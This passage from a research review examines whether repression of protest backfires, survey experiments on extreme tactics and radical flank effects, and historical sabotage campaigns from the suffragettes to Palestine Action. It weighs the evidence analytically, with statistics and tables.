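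Barkan had only a few cities to compare, and officials who kept their police under control may have been better organised in other ways. But the same contrast appeared in Ruud Koopmans's study of the German extreme right between 1990 and 1994. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) reports that he found police intervention tended to escalate protest, especially when it was inconsistent, while bans and trials reduced it. If repression can backfire in favour of neo-Nazis as well as civil rights marchers, then backfire is not evidence that a cause is just.

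Arrests don't always dampen protest, though. During Chile's unrest in 2019, arrests and beatings were followed by more protest, and rubber bullets by less. Legal repression continues after an arrest, and the months of court dates and debts may be what wears a movement down.

### How often repression backfires

Scholars count different things as backfire, so there is no single figure for how often crackdowns backfire. Sun, Tyson and Ritter (2024) complain that political scientists use "backlash" for anything from angry public opinion to terrorism. Three studies of deadly repression show how much the definition matters.

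| Study | Cases | Outcome counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | 38 cases of severe repression of nonviolent tactics worldwide, 1989–2010 | Protesters succeeded | 26.3%, or 10 cases |
| Bjork-James | 28 Bolivian conflicts in which security forces killed people, 1982–2019 | Protesters won what they wanted | 57–58% |
| Francisco | 31 massacres in undemocratic countries | People protested again | Usually, and in larger numbers |

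For *Nonviolent Tactics and Violent State Repression, 1989-2010*, Sutton (2012) searched news and human rights reports for crackdowns instead of starting from famous campaigns. Of the 38 cases, 18 had not appeared in any earlier dataset. The 26% figure is therefore more representative than one based on well-known massacres, which are often well known because they backfired.

Francisco (2004, *After the Massacre*) found that after a killing, the news generally spread well enough and enough leaders survived for people to organise a new protest. But further repression could still deter the people who came, so a larger crowd the following week did not mean victory.

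None of these figures shows how much the repression itself affected the outcome. If the movements in Sutton's sample would have won 40% of the time without being shot at, a success rate of 26% would mean that the shooting worked. If they would have won 10% of the time, it backfired. Governments may also be most likely to shoot at the movements that threaten them most, and those movements might have won anyway.

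Sutton, Butcher and Svensson (2014), in *Explaining political jiu-jitsu*, used global data from 1989 to 2011 to study which attacks on unarmed protesters backfire. Killings were more likely to increase protest turnout and prompt security force defections where a campaign organisation already existed. Prior organisation made no difference to the reaction abroad. Among established campaigns, those with their own media, such as newspapers or websites, were more likely to benefit at home and abroad. This supports Martin's emphasis on exposure.

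### Backfire without sympathy

Bjork-James (2024), in *When Does Lethal Repression Fail?*, questions whether repression fails because of moral contrast. In July 2003 residents of Santa Rosa del Sara, in Bolivia, blocked a highway and shut the valves of a gas pipeline to demand local development. The government sent 350 soldiers and police, who killed one man. The crowd, armed with sticks and stones, took the pipeline valve back, and the next day the regional government agreed to pay for road improvements. That October, security forces killed dozens of people during protests against gas privatisation, and the president fled the country.

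In both cases protesters fought back. Across the Bolivian conflicts, movements whose members killed soldiers or police won about as often as those whose members did not. Bjork-James concludes that movements won because the government could not disperse them. On this view, when a government kills protesters and still can't reopen a road, the killing matters more because it shows how weak the government is than because it causes outrage.

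Bolivia has a long tradition of combative protest that much of the public accepts, so the finding may not hold in other countries. Within Bolivia, repression consistently succeeded against armed groups and in conflicts between two political parties. Bjork-James cites Egypt as a similar case. In August 2013, its new military government massacred more than 900 Islamist demonstrators without provoking a backlash, because much of the country already opposed the demonstrators.

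### Anger or information

People might join a protest after a crackdown because they are angry, or because they learn from it that the government is worse than they thought or that the protesters have a chance. Aytaç, Schiumerini and Stokes (2018), in *Why Do People Join Backlash Protests?*, tested these explanations in Turkey. In May 2013 police in Istanbul had used tear gas on a small group occupying Gezi Park to save its trees, and protests then spread across the country. Their experiment, carried out after the uprising, favoured the anger explanation.

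*Repression and Dissent in Moments of Uncertainty* reached a similar conclusion in Zimbabwe by interviewing the same people before and after unrest. Repression nearby made opposition supporters and people with no party more willing to protest, even though they thought protest had become riskier. Supporters of the ruling party did not mobilise in response. Events that people had followed only on social media had little effect, so video alone may not spread outrage very far. The study measured intentions, and some people who said they would protest may not have done so.

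Villagrán (2025), in *The influence of Political trust on the acceptance of Violence*, used Chilean surveys from 2016 to 2019 and found that as people lost trust in political institutions, they became less accepting of police violence and more tolerant of violence by protesters. The 2025 paper on Bangladesh describes "moral shock", in which visibly unjust repression spreads anger and makes it easier for people to coordinate. In July 2024, during protests there over government job quotas, police shot dead an unarmed student, Abu Sayed, on camera. The prime minister fled less than three weeks later, but by then security forces had killed hundreds more people, so no one can say how much the footage of his death contributed.

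### Who is protesting

The fourth step, judging the force excessive, also depends on who the protesters are. Manekin and Mitts (2022), in *Effective for Whom?*, showed 2,269 Americans and 3,063 Israelis a made-up news article about a protest. They randomly varied the protesters' ethnicity and whether they marched, blocked traffic or destroyed property. Readers rated, from 0 to 10, how violent the protest was and how much it required police action. The averages below are sums of the effects the researchers estimated.

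| Protest | Perceived violence | Need for police |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| White protesters march | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Black protesters march | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| White protesters block traffic | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| **Israel** | | |
| White Jewish protesters march | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Ethiopian Jewish protesters march | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Arab protesters march | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| White Jewish protesters block traffic | 4.2 | 5.1 |

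Israelis rated a march by Arab citizens as more violent, and more in need of police, than a road blockade by white Jews. In the United States, a protest's perceived violence rose about as much when the protesters were Black as when they blocked traffic. The bias came from participants in the majority group. It was largest for peaceful protests, and race made no difference when protesters wrecked police cars.

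In a second experiment, conducted during the protests of June 2020, Americans still saw Black marchers as more violent than white marchers for the same cause. Stating a commitment to nonviolence mainly helped the majority groups. The nonviolent discipline that Sharp and others recommend may therefore be least effective for the people who most need outside sympathy.

The American effects are small and somewhat fragile. *A Comment on Manekin & Mitts 2022* (Dollbaum, Borbáth and Dollbaum, 2023) found that the effects in the first experiment roughly halved and lost significance without the survey weights. With new weights, two of the three effects weakened. The replicators still found extra demand for police against Arab protesters. Manekin and Mitts had also reported that nonviolence raises the chance of success across countries only for dominant ethnic groups. Almost 80% of the rows in those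 data were duplicates, and the result disappeared or weakened when the replicators counted each campaign once.

These readers judged protests, but an earlier experiment by Davenport, McDermott and Armstrong, which Manekin and Mitts describe, comes closer to testing how people judge crackdowns. It found that when white police clashed with Black protesters, white Americans were less likely than Black Americans to blame the police. Film of the police beatings in Selma may have moved so many white viewers partly because it left little doubt about who had attacked whom.

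### Whether protesters need to break the law

The marchers at Selma had defied an order from Alabama's governor, but they had a strong legal claim. Ten days after the beatings, a federal judge ruled that they could march to Montgomery, and they did. The legal position in Birmingham was more complicated. King and others marched there on Good Friday 1963 without a permit and against a state judge's injunction. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions for defying the injunction in 1967, but in 1969 it overturned a fellow marcher's conviction for marching without a permit, because the city's permit rule was unconstitutional. Television viewers saw police attack marchers in both cities before the federal courts had ruled, and many sided with the marchers even though local officials called them lawbreakers.

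Police also attack protesters who have broken no law. On 1 June 2020, officers drove a mostly peaceful crowd away from Lafayette Square, outside the White House, about half an hour before the city's curfew began. The former defence secretary James Mattis was among those who condemned it. If a government is willing to do this, protesters can suffer repression, and perhaps gain from it, without breaking the law.

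Where police usually leave lawful marches alone, breaking a rule makes a confrontation much more likely. It doesn't guarantee that the police will respond violently, as Albany's protesters discovered, and if they do, officials can use the offence to justify it. The American readers in Manekin and Mitts's experiment thought a protest needed more police when protesters blocked traffic than when they only marched. An offence can therefore bring about the second step of the sequence while making the fourth less likely. None of the datasets on deadly repression separates lawful protests from unlawful ones, so nobody has measured which effect is larger.

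## Survey experiments on extreme tactics and radical flanks

Most people learn about protests from news reports, which researchers can write themselves. In a typical survey experiment, they recruit people online and randomly assign each person one version of a report. The cause is the same in every version, but the activists might march with placards in one and block a motorway in another. Participants then say how much they support the group, how much they identify with it and what they think of its cause.

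Survey experiments remove the selection problem because chance decides which tactic each participant reads about. If people who read about a blockade like the protest group less, on average, than people who read about another tactic, and the gap is too large to be luck, the tactic is the reason. But their opinions a few minutes after reading may be a poor guide to what a real blockade would achieve.

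### The activist's dilemma

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments of this kind, with 3,399 participants in total. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump, and the more extreme protests included blocking highways and vandalising property. In all six, people supported the movement less when its protest was more extreme, and in five they also supported its cause less.

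Participants' politics made little difference to how they reacted to extreme tactics. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, conservatives cooled towards anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic entrance, and liberals cooled towards demonstrators who delayed cars carrying Trump supporters to a campaign event. People tended to see the extreme actions as immoral, which weakened their emotional connection to the activists and made them less likely to identify with the movement.

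The dilemma is that extreme actions can reduce public support but also attract attention and put pressure on institutions. Activists may not foresee the loss of support. When the researchers surveyed 121 activists, all but seven were at least "somewhat willing" to take extreme action, and these activists generally expected it to increase public support.

In these experiments, an "extreme" protest is one that people see as harmful, highly disruptive or both. A lawful strike could count as extreme, just as it could count as "nonnormative", so the results don't isolate the effect of breaking the law.

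In a critique titled *Feinberg et al., 2020*, James Ozden objects that such experiments show each kind of protest to everyone assigned to it, while in reality a blockade usually gets far more coverage than a march. How much this matters depends on how the blockade affects the people who hear about it, as in this hypothetical example.

| | March | Blockade that persuades a few | Blockade that repels a few |
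|---|---|---|---|
| People who hear about it | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Change in support among them | +4 points | +1 point | −1 point |
| Supporters gained or lost | +4,000 | +20,000 | −20,000 |

A researcher who compared only the march and the blockade would find the blockade less persuasive in both cases. But with wider coverage, the first blockade gains five times as many supporters as the march, while the second does far more damage than the researcher would infer. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need a control group that reads about no protest.

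### How large the penalty for violence is

Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined 16 studies, with 4,598 participants, that compared support for nonviolent and violent movements. Nonviolent movements received more support, by an average of 0.25 standard deviations (d = 0.25). The standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary.

Psychologists usually call an effect of this size small. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.6, it would be

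0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4 points.

If half of readers would support a movement described as violent, about 60% would support it if it were described as nonviolent. Most people's opinions would be the same either way. If we picked one reader of each description at random, the reader of the nonviolent one would be more supportive about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if tactics made no difference.

A 10-point gain could still decide a close referendum if it lasted until polling day. But the average compares violence with nonviolence, so we can't use it to judge whether a sit-in loses more support than a permitted march.

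Some evidence from real protests is consistent with this. In their 2024 review, Shuman and colleagues describe a study that used machine learning to identify violence in photographs tweeted from protests in Hong Kong, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain and Venezuela. Where the pictures showed more violence by protesters, fewer people attended later protests. People may have stayed away because they disapproved of the violence or because they were afraid of getting hurt.

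### Disliking the activists without abandoning the cause

Climate protest may be an exception to the finding that extreme tactics damage the cause. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene, 2025) describes two experiments that Jarren Nylund and colleagues ran with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded a building and defaced it with spray paint. The building was either a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shop or shopping centre.

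Participants in both samples thought the more extreme activists less moral and supported them less. But the British participants, whom the researchers questioned in more detail, were more concerned about climate change and more willing to take action after reading about the extreme protest than after reading about the rally. It made no difference whether the protest targeted shoppers or an oil company, even though shoppers have much less control over oil production.

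Nylund suggests that people may separate activists from their cause more easily when the cause is climate change. However, the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* (2025) reports that such tactics also lowered support for policies to limit climate change.

A much larger experiment in Germany, with over 11,000 respondents, also found that disruptive tactics harmed the cause, reducing both support for the protests and climate awareness. The researchers independently varied how disruptive a climate protest was, whether the police responded violently and whether bystanders were left personally worse off. This last factor made no difference.

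Violent policing also reduced support, even when the protesters had disrupted nothing, and especially among people who trusted the police. This is the opposite of repression backfire. Perhaps these respondents assumed that the police had a reason to use force, which can be harder to assume when watching film of an actual beating.

Surveys during a real campaign fit Nylund's results better. In April 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil, which wanted an end to new oil and gas projects, blockaded oil depots. Its popularity fell over three surveys, until only 18% of the public supported its protests, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). Support for the climate policies it wanted did not fall.

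The evidence that extreme tactics harm the activists' own reputation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that these tactics harm the cause. Researchers who ask only whether people support "the movement" can easily confuse the two effects.

### Haines and the funding of civil rights groups

Unpopular activists might even help more moderate groups that share their aims. The sociologist Herbert Haines made the classic case for this positive radical flank effect in a 1984 study of civil rights organisations' funding between 1957 and 1970. As more radical Black organisations emerged, moderate ones such as the NAACP received more money from white donors. Haines argued that the expected "white backlash" had not happened, at least among donors.

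A donation is better evidence of support than an answer in a survey. But donors in those years had other reasons to give more, because they had watched police attack marchers on television and seen civil rights organisations win major laws. Cause and effect could also run the other way. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg point out in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022) that activists may turn to radical tactics because a moderate group is already attracting most of the attention.

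A nonviolent group can be a radical flank. Haines's encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects* defines radicalism by how legitimate a group's aims, language and tactics seem to outsiders. By that standard, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which was nonviolent but often defied the law, could count as radical compared with the NAACP.

### Radical tactics and radical aims

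Simpson and colleagues tested the effect in two experiments with 2,772 participants. In the first, participants read about one animal rights group and then another. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately. The group wanted either better farm conditions and less meat-eating or an end to the use of animals for food. Its members either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic and poured animal blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, with some also advocating violence against farmers.

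The second group was always the same. It held peaceful demonstrations and explained how people could pressure their representatives. Any difference in how participants rated it must therefore have come from what they had just read about the first group.

| Average support | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the first group | 3.94 | 2.99 | −0.95 |
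| For the second, moderate group | 5.01 | 5.25 | +0.24 |

One group's radical tactics increased support for the moderates, but the radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. That exchange may be good for a movement if the moderates negotiate with the government, but it is bad if the radicals need the public's goodwill to survive.

Radical aims did not increase support for the moderates. The researchers suspect that the public judges activists more by their actions than by their stated aims.

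The second experiment used two climate groups. In the version with radical tactics, the first group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. When the first group used these tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2, and people were also more willing to sign the moderate group's petitions or attend its events. As before, radical aims made no difference. Radical tactics did not reduce support for the wider cause in either experiment.

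People seem to have judged the moderates by comparison with the radicals. After reading about stone-throwing, they saw peaceful demonstrations and lobbying as less radical, and they identified more with the people doing them. In both experiments, support rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise it from 50% to 56%. This is a little over half the average advantage that Orazani and colleagues found for nonviolence.

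The researchers acknowledge that the design may exaggerate the contrast, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. Outside an experiment, weeks may pass between reports, and people may remember that "climate activists" threw stones but not which group did it. A movement's opponents also have a strong incentive to encourage that confusion.

### A replication that found nothing

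Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, also ran two experiments, and their results differed. In the first, 485 people read about protests against a university's plan to offer less sustainable food. The main group was peaceful. In one version, a second group harassed people who ignored its petition, and a security guard was injured at its demonstration. Support for the main group was 4.12 on a seven-point scale in that version, compared with 3.36 when both groups were peaceful. The effect was d = 0.50, more than three times as large as in Simpson and colleagues' experiments.

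In the second experiment, 455 people read about an American campaign against fracking. This time the main result was a loss of support for the radicals. People who already sympathised with the campaign reacted more strongly to its tactics.

*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the first experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no effect (d = 0.03). Participants saw the violent group as radical, so they had noticed the difference between the two versions. Kane's sample was less conservative than the original and had a smaller share of women, which might explain some of the difference in results.

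The replication is good evidence against an effect as large as 0.50. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.4. That range still includes 0.14, so the result doesn't contradict Simpson and colleagues. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, a researcher would need about

2 × (2.8 / 0.14)² = 800 people in each group,

or 1,600 in total. Dasch and colleagues' own experiments were also too small to detect it reliably. The simplest reading of all these results is that the gain for moderates is real but small, and that the 0.50 was partly luck.

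### Just Stop Oil on the M25

A Just Stop Oil protest in November 2022 gave researchers a chance to look for a radical flank effect outside an experiment. From 7 to 11 November, the group's supporters climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and forced stretches of the road to close. They injured no one as part of the protest, but it was illegal. According to Just Stop Oil, two of the climbers later pleaded guilty to causing a public nuisance.

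Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance, so it had the polling company YouGov survey a nationally representative sample on 4 November and the same people again from 14 November. Of these, 1,415 answered both times. The questions covered Just Stop Oil, the more moderate environmental organisation Friends of the Earth, and climate policies, including an end to new oil and gas licences and a home insulation programme.

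Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased most tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The researchers attributed this to a positive radical flank effect.

They had no comparison group, because the whole country could see the protests on the news. The COP27 climate summit also ran from 6 to 18 November, and the researchers thought it was the main reason that support for climate policies rose. The link with awareness of Just Stop Oil is better evidence than the overall rise, but it explains only part of it. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point went with a gain of 0.09 in support for Friends of the Earth. That implies a gain of

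0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 points,

about a third of the actual rise of 0.06. Even this part may not be an effect of the protests. Someone who became more interested in the climate during the summit might have both noticed Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth. The first survey may also have encouraged people to compare the two organisations, since it asked about both.

Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies; if anything, the link was slightly negative, but this could be due to chance. There were also weak signs that people who already identified with Friends of the Earth became more supportive of the policies while others became less supportive.

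Of these studies, the M25 survey comes closest to testing how nonviolent lawbreaking affects lawful groups. If the researchers are right, Friends of the Earth gained supporters from an illegal protest it took no part in. Anyone comparing lawful groups with lawbreaking ones would then wrongly credit that gain to lawful methods.

### Five years of German news and comments

*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) studies German climate groups over a longer period, using 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from 2018 to 2023. Fridays for Future mostly held authorised demonstrations, while Last Generation, which began blocking roads in January 2022, relied on unannounced blockades and vandalism. The researchers used a language model to rate how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future,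 after checking its ratings of a sample against those of human readers.

They asked how comments changed after a month with more coverage of either group. The answer depended on the newspaper's politics.

| Change in the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future, per 10 extra articles | Left-leaning site | Right-leaning site |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about Last Generation | +7% | −5% |
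| Articles about Fridays for Future | −10% | +4% |

Last Generation seems to have made the moderates look better on the left-leaning site and worse on the right-leaning one. Both effects are small, since a 7% increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance of a favourable comment to only about 52%.

The gains did not last. Over the whole period, comments on the left-leaning site became more favourable as coverage of climate protest accumulated, but the increase was half as large for coverage of Last Generation as for Fridays for Future. Years of road blockades may have reduced the sympathy that a few weeks of them produced.

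People who comment on newspaper websites are more politically engaged than most readers, and nearly all the comments about Fridays for Future came from two sites, *Die Zeit* and *Die Welt*. Other news could also have changed opinion in the same months. Still, the pattern suggests why studies of radical flanks disagree, since a researcher who averaged the two audiences might find no effect.

A 2025 systematic review by Chamberlain and Madsen also found effects in both directions. According to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, many of the studies found that radicals helped moderates, but harm to moderates was more likely when the radicals used violence. Simpson and colleagues, by contrast, found that moderates gained from a flank that threw stones. Chenoweth and Schock found that armed groups had no clear average effect.

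Chamberlain and Madsen rarely found studies in which the moderates' standing stayed the same. This may reflect what journals publish more than how protest works, because journals are less likely to print a study that finds no effect. Kane posted the failed replication online.

### Which audience, and which outcome

Shuman and colleagues argue in their review that researchers should always say which audience and which outcome a protest affected. By their account, lawful protest seems better at mobilising sympathisers, while disruptive protest seems better at winning policy support from opponents, because the two audiences want different things.

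Sympathisers already agree with the policy, so the movement mainly needs to make joining easy and respectable. A permitted march carries little risk of arrest, and newcomers can attend without seeming like fanatics to their friends. Opponents mostly want the protests to end, so constructive disruption can push them towards concessions.

One of their examples is the reaction to Trump's 2017 ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries. Protesters occupied airports and blocked roads, and public opinion turned against the ban, particularly among people who identified strongly as American and had been more inclined to support it. But the study didn't compare these protests with lawful ones, so it can't show that marches would have done worse.

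A movement with a radical flank might reach both audiences at once. The radicals would cause the disruption, and the moderates would offer a settlement and a place for sympathisers to join. Shuman and colleagues say this possibility needs more research.

The experiments on extreme tactics don't fit this scheme as well as the review suggests. It treats Feinberg and colleagues' results as evidence about mobilisation, meaning support for the protesters. But in five of the six experiments people also became less supportive of the cause, and support for the cause is closer to the policy outcome that disruption is supposed to help. Prior views on the issue made little difference, so resistant participants do not seem to have responded better than others. However, participants had only read about the disruption and had nothing to gain from ending it.

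Shuman and colleagues also acknowledge that hardly any study has measured both outcomes and most of the research comes from Western democracies. Until researchers measure both outcomes in the same experiment, the division between sympathisers and resisters is a plausible way to organise conflicting results, but not an established finding.

### What people do after the survey ends

In the German experiment, personal inconvenience to bystanders made no difference, but respondents only read about the protest and imagined the inconvenience. Someone stuck in traffic for two hours might be much angrier, or might talk about the protest for weeks.

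Experiments also usually record people's first reaction to an unfamiliar group. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest this is one reason laboratory studies tend to find harm from disruptive climate protest, while studies of real campaigns more often find no effect or a benefit. People may get used to a tactic, or forget their annoyance and remember the issue.

Social Change Lab found that public attitudes towards animals worsened at first after activists from Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, a famous British horse race, but had improved six months later, according to Commons Library's summary of the research. An experiment that ended on the day would have recorded only the harm. But much else can influence opinion in six months, so the later improvement is weaker evidence about the protest than the initial drop. Animal Charity Evaluators reports in *Better for Animals* that donations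 and sign-ups to Animal Rising also increased, which suggests that a protest can irritate the general public while attracting committed supporters.

Few experiments measure behaviour, but *Radical Climate Movements* (Sprengholz and Meier, 2024) describes one that did. In it, 1,132 Germans decided how to split a possible €100 prize between themselves and the climate group Last Generation, and the researchers paid out one randomly chosen participant's split. Before deciding, some participants read that politicians condemned the group and that a court had jailed one of its members. Others read that politicians and courts had treated it leniently.

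News of harsh treatment did not increase donations. It slightly reduced donations among people who thought Germany's climate policy went too far. Donations also seemed to fall among those who wanted a stronger policy, though chance could explain that difference. The few people who considered the government's response both strict and inappropriate did give more. Many participants disliked Last Generation so much that they saw nothing wrong with punishing it.

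Surveys also can't measure pressure on a target that doesn't need public support. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) notes that disruption may work as in Luders's model, by making decision-makers lose more if they resist than if they give in. An oil company whose depots are blocked has to weigh its lost sales, which may be just as large when the public dislikes the protesters. Public opinion matters more when elected politicians decide, because they may gain votes by refusing an unpopular group or promising to punish it.

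## Sabotage campaigns and the repression they provoke

Saboteurs plan the destruction of property, usually in secret, and repeat it to force a company or government to change course. They can cost a company money even if the public dislikes them. Sabotage is violent protest because it damages property, but unlike a riot it can go on for years, and many saboteurs try not to hurt anyone.

Writers often treat two effects of a sabotage campaign as one. The target has to pay for repairs, guards and insurance, and may lose contracts or close sites. The movement faces long prison sentences, informers and new laws, some of which also restrict people who only march. A campaign may therefore do serious damage to a company and still leave the movement worse off.

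### The suffragettes, 1912 to 1914

The Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU), led by Emmeline Pankhurst and her daughter Christabel, demanded votes for British women. Its members, the suffragettes, began by heckling politicians. They first broke windows in 1908, and by 1913 some were burning empty houses and planting bombs. *Suffrage 100* (Riddell and Cowman, 2018), a discussion between historians at Britain's National Archives, says that milder protests continued alongside the attacks. For example, women stood up in church and prayed aloud for prisoners on hunger strike.

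The suffragette campaign reportedly included 52 arson and bomb attacks in May 1913 alone. The historian C. J. Bearman counted 337 incidents reported in the WSPU's own newspaper, according to The Country Seat's *Inflamed passions* (2021), a history of attacks on country houses. The online encyclopedia article *Suffragette bombing and arson campaign* puts the damage at about £700,000, or roughly £85 million in 2023 money, excluding works of art and minor attacks. Bearman's wider estimate put the cost to the economy at £1 million to £2 million in 1913 and 1914. The campaign also injured people, including postmen who were severely burned.

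The government sent more than 1,000 suffragettes to prison over the campaign, and prison doctors force-fed those who refused to eat. A 1913 law, nicknamed the Cat and Mouse Act, let officials release weakened hunger strikers and arrest them again once they recovered. The Home Secretary, Reginald McKenna, ordered raids on the WSPU's headquarters. According to a National Archives podcast, the WSPU's newspaper came out anyway, with the single word "Raided" on the front page.

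When war broke out in August 1914, the WSPU suspended its campaign and the government released the suffragette prisoners. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property qualification. Women gained the vote on the same terms as men in 1928.

### Did militancy advance or delay the vote?

Historians who think militancy delayed women's suffrage often point to two votes in the House of Commons. In May 1911, MPs backed a women's suffrage bill by 255 to 88. On 28 March 1912, a few weeks after suffragettes had smashed windows across central London, MPs rejected a similar bill by 222 to 208. The bill would have passed this stage if eight of its opponents had voted for it.

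Some MPs blamed the window-smashing for the bill's defeat in 1912, but other things had also changed since 1911. Most Irish Nationalist MPs who voted in 1911 supported the bill, but most opposed it in 1912, largely because they feared a quarrel over suffrage would bring down the government before it gave Ireland home rule. A coal strike kept several Labour MPs who supported the bill away from the vote. Even the 1911 majority had not produced a law, because the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, opposed women's suffrage and his government controlled the parliamentary timetable.

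Bearman accused other historians of ignoring public revulsion at the suffragettes' arson, according to Times Higher Education's *Row erupts over suffragette tale*. Bearman's *An Army Without Discipline* examined more than thirty suffragette demonstrations from 1909 and argued that WSPU employees or "professional" militants had carried out or led them. If so, damage to property was not at first a response to mistreatment by the state, which weakens the common defence that the government drove the women to it. A planned campaign can still work as well as a spontaneous one.

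Membership of the law-abiding National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies rose from about 13,000 in 1909 to more than 50,000 in 1914. Defenders of the militants can argue that militancy drew attention to the cause and made the lawful societies look respectable, while critics can argue that women joined the lawful societies because they disliked what the militants were doing.

On the other side, Riddell distinguishes the public, who found the attacks frightening, from the government, which had reason to fear their return. Riddell believes ministers gave some women the vote partly because they could not face renewed militancy while rebuilding the country after the war. This is plausible, but Riddell offers it as a personal view. Private statements from ministers at the time giving this reason would be strong evidence for it.

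It is very hard to tell whether the arson helped or delayed women's suffrage, because so much changed during the war. The attacks stopped, a coalition took office, and David Lloyd George replaced Asquith. Parliament had to rewrite the voting rules anyway, because millions of men serving away from home had lost their residence qualification. Women had also taken over work that men had left, although the minimum voting age of 30 for women excluded many munitions workers. In June 1917 the Commons approved votes for women by 385 to 55. This was three years after the arson had ended, a gap that anyone crediting the arson must explain. Blaming the arson for the delay requires evidence that Asquith would otherwise have given way before 1914.

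Canada and Germany also gave most women the vote around 1918, without a comparable arson campaign. That suggests the arson was not necessary, though it might still have affected when British women got the vote or on what terms.

### Animal and earth liberation in the United States

The Animal Liberation Front became active in the United States in the late 1970s and the Earth Liberation Front in the 1990s. Neither had formal members. Small cells destroyed property at laboratories, fur farms, timber companies and building sites, then claimed the attacks in the group's name. In 2004 an FBI official, John Lewis, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these and related groups had committed more than 1,100 crimes since 1976 and caused about $110 million in damage.

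In 1997 members of one cell burned down a horse slaughterhouse in Redmond, Oregon, and it never reopened. The following year some of the same people set fires at the Vail ski resort in Colorado to stop it expanding into lynx habitat. They caused about $12 million in damage, but the resort rebuilt and opened the new area. The Redmond fire closed only one plant. The last American horse slaughterhouses shut in 2007, after federal courts upheld Texas and Illinois laws against the trade.

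Pressure on suppliers can hurt a company more than damage to its buildings. Activists against Huntingdon Life Sciences, an animal-testing company, combined lawful protest with harassment and vandalism, and also targeted its banks, insurers and investors. The company lost its commercial insurance, and in 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed its listing. But the British government arranged banking and insurance for the company, which survived. A state can therefore protect an industry it considers important from pressure meant to close it.

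The damage to the movement came later, when federal investigators persuaded a member of the cell behind the Redmond and Vail fires to record conversations with former comrades. Many of those arrested then informed on others. In 2007 a federal judge in Oregon sentenced ten people to prison terms of about three to 13 years, and treated some of the fires as terrorism, which allows longer sentences.

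In 2006 Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which widened an earlier law to cover threats and attacks on firms connected to an animal business. The Act exempts peaceful picketing and other speech that the Constitution protects. But in 2009 federal prosecutors used it against four Californians who had protested outside researchers' homes. A judge dismissed the indictment the next year because prosecutors had not clearly described the alleged crimes, but by then the case had lasted more than a year.

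The movement has not achieved its broad demands, an end to animal experiments and to the destruction of wild land. Its campaigns raised costs for some firms, but the clearest lasting legal change they directly produced was a terrorism law aimed at the activists.

### Palestine Action's campaign against Elbit

Palestine Action, founded in Britain in 2020, set out to shut down the British business of Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms manufacturer. It damaged sites and also broke the law nonviolently, by occupying and blockading them. Its targets included banks and other firms that it believed helped Elbit.

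Elite KL, a British subsidiary of Elbit, saw its operating profit fall by 75% in 2022 and blamed mainly security costs, according to The Irish Times' *Israeli arms manufacturer closes UK facility targeted by Palestine Action* (2025). Elbit later sold the firm, and the new owners said they would cancel its defence contracts. Elbit Systems UK went from an operating profit of £3.8 million in 2023 to a loss of £4.7 million in 2024, according to European Jewish Press' *Israeli firm Elbit shutters Bristol site in UK amid repeated harassment*.

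The Elite KL figures are the best evidence that the campaign imposed costs, because the company itself gave the reason for them. The other cases are less clear. Elbit sold part of its business in Oldham after 18 months of protests, but a local peace group had protested there too. Elbit also left a £160 million navy training programme and entered talks about leaving another contract worth £123 million. The left-wing Morning Star's *Palestine Action's protests cost Israeli arms firm two lucrative contracts with MoD* credits the activists, though the defence ministry may have had other reasons.

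These sums are small for the parent company. The change from profit to loss in Britain was £8.5 million (about $11 million), while Elbit's worldwide sales in 2024 were around $6.8 billion. In August 2025 the magazine *Private Eye* reported that Elbit was part of a consortium close to winning a £2 billion British defence contract, but according to press reports the bid failed early in 2026.

The activists' punishments became much harsher after a break-in at Elbit's factory near Bristol in August 2024. Four people caused £1.2 million of damage, and one of them struck a police sergeant and fractured her spine, according to ABC News' *London judge sentences Palestine Action activists for raid at Israeli defense factory* (2026). In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Johnson* (2026), the judge noted that none of them had a previous conviction, but he found that the crime had a "terrorist connection".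 He imposed sentences of between four years eight months and seven years eight months, of which they must serve at least two-thirds. Each also faces 15 years of terrorist notification requirements, according to a report by the journalists' association AEJ UK, *Palestine Action activists sentenced for alleged “terrorism connection”*.

### The ban and its effect on lawful supporters

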